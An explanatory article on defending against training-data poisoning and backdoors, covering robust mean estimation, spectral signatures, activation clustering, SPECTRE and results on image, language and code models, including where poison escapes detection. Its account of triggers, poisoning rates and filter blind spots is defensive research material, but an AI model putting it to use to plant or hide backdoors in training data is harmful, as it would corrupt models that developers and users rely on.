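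Suppose the correlation between height and arm span is 0.9. A record of someone two standard deviations above average in height and two below in arm span would pass a check that tests each column separately with a cut-off of three standard deviations. But its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, because very few tall people have short arms. Someone two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of only 2.1.

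The distance is only as accurate as the estimates of μ and Σ. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this with the brain and body weights of 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. When they compute the covariance from all 28, the dinosaurs stretch it in their direction, so their distances are unremarkable. Roughly speaking, the minimum covariance determinant method instead searches for the half of the data (or a larger share) that fits in the smallest ellipse, and estimates μ and Σ from those points. The dinosaurs' distances then become large. The method needs more points than dimensions, works best with at least five times as many, and is unsuitable beyond about 20 dimensions.

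Training data often have thousands of dimensions, which creates a much larger problem. Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent coordinates, each with variance one. A clean point then typically lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the centre, because so many small deviations add up. Now suppose a poisoner makes 1% of the data bad points, each one unit above average in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks odd, since many clean values are one standard deviation above average. Each bad point is also 100 units from the centre, like a typical clean point. But because the bad points all lie in the same direction, together they move the average a distance of one unit.

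Along the diagonal line on which all the coordinates increase together, the bad points are at 100 and nearly all the clean ones are within 3 of the centre. The bad points are obvious along that line, but there are infinitely many lines to check. Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't solve the problem, because the small errors in the coordinates can add up to about ε√d in d dimensions. The Tukey median, an older method, in effect checks every direction and is accurate, but it is too slow to compute in high dimensions.

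### The filter

An efficient method arrived in 2016 with *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It depends on the fact that bad points can't move the average much without also increasing the variance. Suppose a share ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction. Those points must lie, on average, δ/ε out in that direction, so they add at least

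ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along it. With ε at 1%, moving the average by half a unit adds 25 to a variance that should be 1. The direction with the largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is easy to compute, so the defender does not have to search through all the directions.

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turned this into a procedure they could run on real data:

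1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of all the points.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, plus a small allowance, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction. (Using the median as the centre works better in practice than using the mean.)
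4. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would have, and remove those points.
5. Start again with the points that remain.

Step 4 will remove some clean points. The proof still holds if enough of the removed points are bad, for example two-thirds, so that each round leaves the data cleaner.

The accuracy of the result depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. The table omits constant factors and most logarithmic factors.

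| Clean data | Points needed | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance one in every direction, tails no heavier than a bell curve's | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | d/ε | σ√ε |
| Bell-shaped, covariance unknown (the estimate is of the covariance) | d²/ε² | ε log(1/ε) |

None of the errors grows with the number of dimensions. When ε is 1%, the first is about 0.02 and the second about 0.1σ, while the poisoner in the example above moved the plain average by 1.

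In tests on artificial data with 10% bad points and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter's average was almost as accurate as the average of the clean points alone, while the errors of the plain average and of simple pruning grew with the dimension. But Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers, because the thresholds in the proof were too conservative. They instead searched for a threshold that discards a fraction of the points between 0.5ε and 1.5ε. Once the filter has detected excess variance, the amount of data it removes therefore depends largely on the defender's guess at ε.

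### Quantum entropy scores

The filter checks one direction per round, so a poisoner who spreads bad points over many perpendicular directions can force it to run as many as d rounds. A defender who stops after the first round catches only the bad points in one of those directions. Total distance covers all directions at once, but thousands of ordinary deviations obscure a large one in a single direction, as in the 10,000-coordinate example.

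Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a compromise. Their score for the point xᵢ is

τᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (xᵢ − μ), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ)

The matrix U amounts to a set of weights, one for each principal direction of the data, that add up to one. A direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to e^(αλ), and the score is the weighted sum of the point's squared distances along all the directions. If α is 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared total distance divided by d. As α grows, the weight moves to the directions with the most variance, until only the top one counts. (The name comes from a formula in quantum physics that measures how evenly the weights are spread. The method runs on an ordinary computer.)

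A made-up example with 100 directions shows the difference. One group of bad points has raised the variance along direction 1 to 5, another has raised it along direction 2 to 4, and the other 98 directions have variance 1. The calculation follows Dong and colleagues' experiments in dividing Σ by its largest variance and setting α to 4. Every point is one unit from the centre in each direction unless the table gives a different distance.

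| Point | Total distance (α = 0) | Quantum entropy (α = 4) | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, 7 units out in direction 1 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 49.0 |
| Bad, 6 units out in direction 2 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The top-direction score misses the second group completely, and total distance barely registers either. The quantum entropy score picks out both.

Dong and colleagues tested the score on artificial data, on words from Wikipedia mixed into a passage of Sherlock Holmes, and on about 4,500 small photographs mixed with about 500 others in which they had set one pixel to a fixed value. The altered photographs resemble images with a very small backdoor trigger, but the team did not train a model on them. In all three tests, over a wide range of α, the score ranked outliers above clean points more reliably than either extreme did. On the artificial data, nearest-neighbour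 scores, the local outlier factor and isolation forest all did poorly, and the score's advantage over the top-direction score grew as the outliers spread over more directions.

A filter that uses these scores is also faster, because its number of rounds grows with the square of log d instead of d. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) later achieved similar speed under more general conditions.

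### What the guarantees require

The proofs rest on a condition that Diakonikolas and Kane call stability. Deleting any share ε of the clean points must change their average by no more than a small δ in any direction and leave the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. Bell-shaped data meet this condition once there are enough points, but real classes often don't. If 5% of the clean photographs labelled "boat" show boats at night, deleting them may noticeably change the variance along the direction that separates day from night, and the filter may then treat the night photographs as contamination.

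The defender also needs an upper bound on ε, which must be well below one half. The proof still holds if the defender overestimates ε, as Dong and colleagues note, but the error guarantee weakens as the estimate grows. An overestimate can also make the filter remove too much clean data. If the true share of corrupted points is 1% and the defender guesses 5%, a filter tuned to discard between 2.5% and 7.5% of the points will discard mostly clean ones.

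Clean images vary much more in overall brightness than in some fine details, so the direction with the most variance usually has nothing to do with the poisoning. The defender therefore has to rescale the data first so that clean examples have variance one in every direction. This step, called whitening, requires the covariance of the clean data, which is hard to estimate without already knowing which examples are clean. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the covariance from separate clean data, such as about 5,000 other photographs from the same collection.

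Without such a set, the defender must estimate the covariance from the contaminated sample. As the last row of the error table shows, the required number of points then grows with the square of the dimension, roughly because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries. For 4,096 dimensions and ε at 5%, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) applies these tools to the internal representations of neural networks. With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 images per class, it had to reduce the number of dimensions first.

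Newer algorithms need far fewer points if the defender accepts a fixed accuracy instead of one that improves as ε shrinks. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) reduces the requirement to roughly ε²d² points and gives evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. In the same example, that is about 42,000 points before constant factors, still more than eight times as many as Hayase and colleagues had.

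Skipping the covariance estimate has drawbacks too. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) study linear regression, which means fitting a linear formula, on contaminated data. The number of points their algorithm needs grows only in proportion to the dimension d, apart from logarithmic factors. But its error grows with √(εκ), where ε is the contaminated fraction and κ is the ratio of the largest clean variance to the smallest, and it works only if ε is below roughly 1/κ. If the variance of the clean data is a thousand times larger in one direction than in another, ε must be below roughly 0.1%. They also give evidence that fast algorithms need many more points to avoid some limit of this kind.

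When there are few points, a filter can raise false alarms even if the covariance is known. Given 1,000 clean points in 4,000 dimensions with a true variance of 1, some direction will have a sample variance of about 9 by chance, so a filter with the standard threshold would start removing clean points. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, correct the threshold by adding a term that depends on √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of points. With this correction, the filter based on quantum entropy scores performed best overall and was often as accurate as the average of the clean points, even with fewer points than dimensions. This held only when the clean data were reasonably close to a bell curve.

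### An accurate average with the bad points still in the data

All these guarantees concern the accuracy of the estimate. A developer who wants to remove poisoned data needs to know which examples are bad, and an accurate average does not identify them.

An estimator can estimate the average well without identifying every bad point, partly because the effects of bad points can cancel out. Suppose the 10,000-coordinate example has a million points, of which 10,000 are bad and lie 100 units from the centre. If the bad points all lie in the same direction, they move the average by 1. If they lie in random directions, they move it by about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that it may be impossible to distinguish randomly scattered points like these from clean ones, and that an estimator doesn't need to, because it only has to deal with outliers that affect the average.

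A coordinated group can also escape removal if it is small and not too far out. Suppose 1% of the points all lie three standard deviations from the centre in the same direction. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1.09. The filter that Anderson and Phillips describe stops when the largest variance in any direction is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is about 1.14 here. With enough data for chance variation to be negligible, the filter removes nothing, so its true-positive rate is zero even though its average is very accurate, off by only 0.03. Such a group may still be enough for a backdoor, because the poisoner only needs the model to associate the trigger with the label. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) reports that a test based on the MAD was ineffective against a backdoor in a classifier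 of radio signals when only a few training samples were poisoned.

A filter may remove clean points. Diakonikolas and colleagues added false records to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The original data form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The false records ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it, but the filter also removed records of real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues think it reasonable for any robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. Losing four people barely changes an average over more than a thousand, but a model trained on the filtered data would have no examples from Turkey.

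## Tests on a trained model's internal representations

A backdoor trigger can be too small for any score computed on the raw data to detect. Changing one pixel alters 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, and clean photographs of the same class differ from one another in nearly all of them. But a model that has learned the backdoor must respond strongly to that pixel, so a defender can train a model on the suspect data and look for the poison in the model's internal response to each example.

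Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. Training adjusts the layers so that inputs with different labels end up with different representations, which makes them easier to classify. If a grey pixel always comes with the label "bird", the network can lower its loss by giving that pixel a lot of weight, which turns a tiny difference in the image into a large one in the representation.

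*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applied the same test to pixels and to representations, and the test found the poisoned images only in the representations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar result for handwritten digits. With a tenth of each class poisoned, sorting the raw images into two groups matched the true division into clean and poisoned for 58.6% of the images, compared with 99.97% for sorting the representations.

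### The separability assumption

These tests rely on the separability assumption, which is that clean and poisoned examples with the same label form distinct groups in a model's representations. Tran and colleagues give an exact version. Within one class, let F be the mixture of clean and poisoned representations, with a share ε poisoned. Let μ be the average of F and v the direction in which F has the most variance. The two groups are ε-spectrally separable if there is some threshold t for which

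share of clean examples with |(x − μ) · v| > t is less than ε

share of poisoned examples with |(x − μ) · v| < t is less than ε

For a class of 10,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, the definition requires that fewer than 25 poisoned examples lie inside the threshold and fewer than 475 clean ones lie outside it. A class can therefore meet the definition with almost as many clean examples as poisoned ones outside the threshold.

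Whether the assumption holds depends on the model as well as the data. The groups may separate in one layer of a network but not in another, and there is no reason to expect them to separate at all in a model that failed to learn the backdoor. A defender can't check the assumption directly without already knowing which examples are poisoned.

### Spectral signatures

The test that Tran and colleagues built on this definition has six steps:

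1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take the representation R(x) of every training example from one of the later layers. For each label, subtract the average representation of the examples with that label.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction: τ = ((R(x) − average) · v)².
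5. In each class, remove the highest-scoring examples. The number to remove is 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples the defender assumes there are.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

This test is roughly one round of the robust-statistics filter, applied to representations. Unlike the filter, which stops if the largest variance looks normal, it removes examples from every class, whether or not the class contains corrupted data.

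Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the groups are separable. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

‖clean average − poisoned average‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be about 11σ apart when ε is 5% of the class, and about 24σ apart when it is 1%. A smaller group has to lie farther out because it adds less to the variance.

An example with ε at 5%, σ at 1 and averages 11 units apart shows how the proof works. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε) × 11², or about 5.7, to the variance along the line joining their averages. The spread within the groups adds at most 1 in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie close to that line, and some algebra shows that the averages are still at least 10 units apart along that direction.

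Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, then implies that at most 5% of either group lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its own average. If the averages are exactly 10 units apart along v, the overall average is 0.5 from the clean one and 9.5 from the poisoned one. At least 95% of the clean examples therefore lie within 4.97 units of the overall average, and at least 95% of the poisoned ones lie 5.03 or more away, so a threshold of 5 separates them. This separation depends on ε being small. If nearly half the class were poisoned, the overall average would fall midway between the groups and both would get similar scores.

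The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real data may separate with a smaller gap. The proof also assumes unlimited data. The finite-sample version requires a number of examples proportional to d/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and ε at 5%, that is more than 80,000 examples per class before constant factors, far more than common image datasets have. The proof also does not show that training will produce the gap, so that has to be tested by experiment.

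### Results on small photographs

Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs for each of ten labels. They marked photographs from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L and added them to the training set with another class's label. The table gives some of their results. The attack success rate is the share of marked test images that the network assigns to the poisoner's chosen class, and the last column gives the same rate for a network trained without the poisoned images.

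| Target label | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

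Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between about 92% and 93% throughout. The test missed the most poisoned images in the runs where the backdoor had worked least well. This fits the idea that training amplifies the trigger, since a trigger that the network has only half learned stands out less. The 57 leftover images were too few to restore the backdoor, though perhaps not by much, since Hayase and colleagues later found that a similar one-pixel attack on the same dataset becomes ineffective at around 64 images.

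Detection depends on the direction along which the representations are measured, as well as on the choice of representation. The lengths of the clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially, so a simple distance score would have missed much of the poison. Adding marked car images to one class of cats raised the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031.

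A class with a lot of natural variety might hide poisoned images, so Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs when they added marked cars to this class, and left at most six when they labelled marked pets as cars. The merged class was an easier case than it sounds, though, because training does little to separate the representations of cats and dogs when they share a label.

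### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues observe that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by its speed-limit features. If a poisoner puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", the network learns to respond to the combination of a stop sign and a sticker. The two kinds of input should therefore produce different activations (the numbers that a layer's units output).

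The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer, and groups them by label. They then reduce each group to about ten dimensions and split it into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that using the last hidden layer alone worked better than using all the layers, probably because early layers mostly encode low-level features such as edges.

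K-means always returns two clusters, even for a perfectly clean class, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is suspect. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the cluster and use it to classify the examples in the cluster. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison, and the most common other label suggests which class the poisoner took the images from.
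- **Relative size.** If the defender believes that at most some share of a class is poisoned, a cluster smaller than that share is suspect.
- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well, and the defender then treats the smaller one as poisoned.

They applied each check to ten classes from three datasets, once with poison and once without.

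| Check | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio | 3.5 to 315 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Reclassification separated poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin, but it requires training another network. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, so no single threshold would have labeled every class correctly. Relative cluster size worked here, but a clean class that happens to split 80 to 20 would look poisoned.

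The clustering itself was almost perfect. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the F1 score, which is high only if precision and the true-positive rate are both high, was 99.96%. It was 100% on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, and 100% on film reviews where the poisoned ones ended with the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". It stayed above 99.6% when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6.

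A person can also check a suspect cluster quickly. A mosaic of the images in the poisoned traffic-sign cluster clearly showed stop signs with notes stuck on them. The most characteristic words in the poisoned cluster of film reviews labelled negative included "good" and "fun". Once the defender knows the true class, they can correct the labels instead of deleting the examples. When Chen and colleagues trained a digit classifier further on relabelled images, its error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% to under 2%.

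These conditions were favourable because the trigger was conspicuous and the poison made up about a tenth of the class or more. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), feature clustering does not separate poisoned and clean examples well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can also fail when the trigger is subtle, because the test does not whiten the data first, so clean examples still vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the representations of clean photographs have a standard deviation of 10 units along a direction that separates bright images from dark ones, but only 1 unit along the direction that separates clean images from poisoned ones. If 2.5% of the class is poisoned and lies 12 units away along the second direction, the poisoned images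 are easy to distinguish along that direction. But they raise the variance there only from 1 to about 4.5, far below the 100 along the first direction, so the test scores images by brightness.

SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, adds the whitening step. In the example, both clean variances become 1, and the poisoned direction, at 4.5, then has the most variance. The procedure for a single class is:

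1. Reduce the representations to k dimensions, keeping the directions with the most variance.
2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean data with a robust method.
3. Rescale all the examples with those estimates.
4. Score the examples with quantum entropy scores and remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three tests on CIFAR-10. They poisoned the data with photographs of trucks, each marked with one coloured pixel and labelled "deer". The table gives the attack success rate after they removed the flagged images and retrained the model.

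| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures worked with 500 poisoned images but failed with roughly 64 to 256, where the attack still partly or largely succeeded. In the earlier experiments on the same dataset, the test usually worked with 250, so its success evidently depends on details such as the classes and the position of the pixel. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster was poisoned, but then removed a random selection from it instead of the whole cluster.

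With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor was stronger after either of the older tests than with no defence. For spectral signatures, Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean images. The resulting rise in the poison's share of the class can't be the whole explanation, because even if all 187 or so removed images were clean, the share would rise only from about 2.4% to 2.5%. The removed images may have been especially useful for teaching the network what deer look like, or some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

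SPECTRE also removed backdoors whose trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. In those runs the attack success rate never exceeded 0.4% after SPECTRE, while it stayed above 80% after either of the other tests.

The robust estimate was essential. Hayase and colleagues tested the procedure on 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger. It found none of them without rescaling, 51 when rescaling used the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust one. The ordinary covariance did worse because of masking. The poison inflates it, so rescaling with it shrinks the gap the defender is trying to find.

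The choice of score also mattered. The next table shows how many poisoned images remain after removal for different values of α, which controls how strongly the score favours high-variance directions. The poisoner divides the images into one, two or three groups and marks each group with a different pixel.

| Poison | Total distance (α = 0) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
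| 500 images, one pixel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 250 images, two pixels | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62 images, three pixels | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Total distance did worst against the smallest amount of poison, and the top direction alone did worst against the larger amounts. An α of 4 matched or beat every alternative in all three cases, but it failed to remove 30 of the 250 images in the second row.

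The number of dimensions was harder to set. One attack required at most 55 and another at least 85. Fixing it at 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE instead tries many values. For each, it removes the suspected examples, rescales all the data with the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the average score. It keeps the value with the highest average, because the poison should stand out most when it has not contributed to the covariance. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

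The same calculation can identify the poisoned class, so the defender doesn't have to delete examples from the other classes. It identified the right class in every experiment where the attack had succeeded more than a third of the time. All the experiments used one small-image dataset, and the defender knew how many images were poisoned, although Hayase and colleagues report that the results are not sensitive to the number of examples removed.

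### Watermarks that nobody planted

These tests can show that a network represents some examples differently from others with the same label, but not that somebody planted those examples. Suppose one photo agency supplied a quarter of the images labelled "carton" in a collection and stamped its watermark on each. The watermark predicts the label, so training might amplify it as it would a trigger. A defender might then remove the agency's legitimate photographs.

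Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that reach right answers through accidental clues. Anders and colleagues added the same small grey patch to images in two copies of CIFAR-10. In one copy, they patched a quarter of the airplanes and left the labels alone. In the other, they patched 10% of all images and relabelled them "airplane".

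Spectral-signature scores ranked the relabelled images almost perfectly above the rest, but did no better than chance at picking out the genuine airplanes with the patch. Anders and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can recognise a patched airplane from its other features, whereas only the patch supports labelling a frog "airplane".

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Ten per cent of the whole training set is about 5,000 images, so the backdoor roughly doubled the size of the airplane class. The network was also weak, with accuracy below 50% on clean images.

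An artefact that is common in one class therefore doesn't necessarily produce the signature of a backdoor. It is more likely to if the marked images are otherwise hard to classify, because the network then has to rely on the mark. One kind of attack exploits this by distorting photographs of deer so that a network has trouble recognising them, adding a small pattern in the corners, and keeping the correct label. Hayase and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed all 250 such images in one experiment, but only 1 of 125 in another. A natural watermark on blurred or cluttered photographs could plausibly produce the same signature, though neither study tested that case.

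Real datasets contain artefacts that models have learned. Anders and colleagues searched ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, by grouping images according to which pixels most influenced a network's answer. They found clusters of garbage trucks and cartons with watermarks, and a large cluster of nearly identical laptops. A person still had to inspect each cluster to decide whether it was a problem, and some classes with little sign of clustering also contained artefacts.

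Activation clustering also has trouble detecting natural backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers in models nobody has attacked. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of sets that included images with these patterns overlapped with those of entirely clean sets, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

### Language and code models

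Both older tests remain in use for images. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines them in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses the tests to find suspicious images in its own data, and the system uses information from those images to erase the backdoor after training.

Text is harder, partly because a model that writes text has no short list of labels for dividing its training data. A defender may have to treat the whole varied dataset as one class. Even so, the separability assumption seems to hold for some backdoors in language models. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of four question-answering datasets and used them to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. The triggers were odd words, a fixed sentence or a biblical style, and the poisoned answers all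 ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

CUBE, a method that clusters hidden representations, reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. On the WebQA dataset, it caught every poisoned example, but its F1 score was about 50%, so roughly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. The fixed ending made the poisoned examples more alike than a careful poisoner would want.

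Zhao and colleagues score each example on its own, without comparing it to others. They compute the example's gradient, the set of adjustments that training on it would make to the model's output layer, and measure how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. They argue that a poisoned example's gradient spreads more evenly because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from it. This score also found all the poisoned examples, and a little over half of the examples it flagged on WebQA were poisoned.

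Results on code are less consistent. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python functions. Each poisoned function had a trigger and the same false summary, which described the function as safe. The triggers were a fixed piece of code, code generated from a random grammar, or changes adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

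The table gives the attack success rate after removal and retraining. It compares the usual settings, which use the top ten directions instead of one, with the best of the 28 combinations that Le and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the dataset | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Random grammar | 1% | 0% | 0% |
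| Random grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Random grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The defence did worse as the amount of poison rose, although in theory more poison should be easier to find. A likely reason is that 1% poison is already enough for a fully successful attack, so at 10% a filter may have to remove more than nine-tenths of the poison to make any difference. This would also explain why the true-positive rate was a poor predictor of whether the attack still worked (rank correlation 0.31). The share of the remaining examples that were clean was a better predictor (0.76), but a defender can't calculate either figure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

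The best settings also depended on the poisoning rate, so a defender who doesn't know the rate can't tell which settings to use. At a rate of 1%, attacks still succeeded 11% of the time on average with settings that used at least ten directions, and 98% of the time with settings that used one to three. At higher rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

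Le and colleagues then tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned. After they applied spectral signatures with the usual settings, the adapted trigger still worked 25% of the time, and the fixed and random grammar triggers worked every time. When they used knowledge of the attack to choose the settings, the adapted trigger's success rate fell to 12.5% and the random grammar trigger's to 50%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

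The test may miss some poisoned functions partly because its scores depend on ordinary properties of code, such as length. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned functions it missed were longer on average than those it caught when the representations came from the model CodeBERT, but shorter when they came from CodeT5.

Detection is much worse when the poisoned examples contain no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested an attack that replaced secure code with working but vulnerable code and left the task descriptions unchanged. With 20% of the examples poisoned, spectral signatures reached an F1 score of 0.34 at best, with a true-positive rate of 25% and a precision of 50%. With 5% poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.19. Activation clustering reached an F1 score of at most 0.40, and in one configuration it flagged about 61%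 of the examples in a dataset with no poison.

Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, did better on the same data, with F1 scores from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%. It has the advantage of looking for the harmful code itself. The experiment was small, with about 1,200 training examples, and CodeBERT, one of its three models, generated poor code even without poison. But the representation tests' weak results fit the theory, since the poison had no trigger for training to amplify.

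Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, also studied poison without a trigger, but examined the finished models rather than the data. They fine-tuned language models to insert chosen content whenever the models performed one particular task, such as writing a short verse. To find the affected task, they compared each fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's over 141 tasks. Comparing the two models' internal representations did not locate the task any better.

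## False positives: base rates, thresholds and the data that are lost

Every test described so far can flag clean examples. When poison is rare, nearly all the flagged examples can be clean, even if the test is accurate. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a test with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about 1 flagged document in 400 is poisoned.

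Precision depends on the two rates and on ε, the contamination rate of the whole dataset:

precision = (ε × true-positive rate) / (ε × true-positive rate + (1 − ε) × false-positive rate)

Here ε is 0.0025%. At the table's true-positive rate of 99%, half the flags are right when the false-positive rate is also about 0.0025%, because the two terms in the denominator are then equal. That rate is 400 times lower than 1%.

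| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.0025% | 250 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 71% |

Moving from the first row to the fourth requires a much better score. If the scores of clean documents followed a bell curve, a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above their average would give a false-positive rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.0025% would require a threshold about 4.1 standard deviations above it. To catch 99% of the poison as well, the average poisoned document would have to score about 6.4 standard deviations above the average clean one. Real scores often have heavier tails than a bell curve, which requires an even larger gap.

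A detector can have a high AUROC, the usual summary measure, and still have low precision. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, a detector for poisoned pairs of images and captions, with an average AUROC of 0.987. But to catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to flag 5.79% of the clean ones on average. Only 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

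A precision of 1 in 400 is far too low if someone has to read the flagged documents, but it may be acceptable if they are simply deleted. The 100,000 flagged documents are only 1% of the dataset, and losing a random 1% of a large web collection would do little damage. However, an outlier test removes the most unusual documents, and some of those may be the only ones of their kind.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

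The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all the largest ones, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

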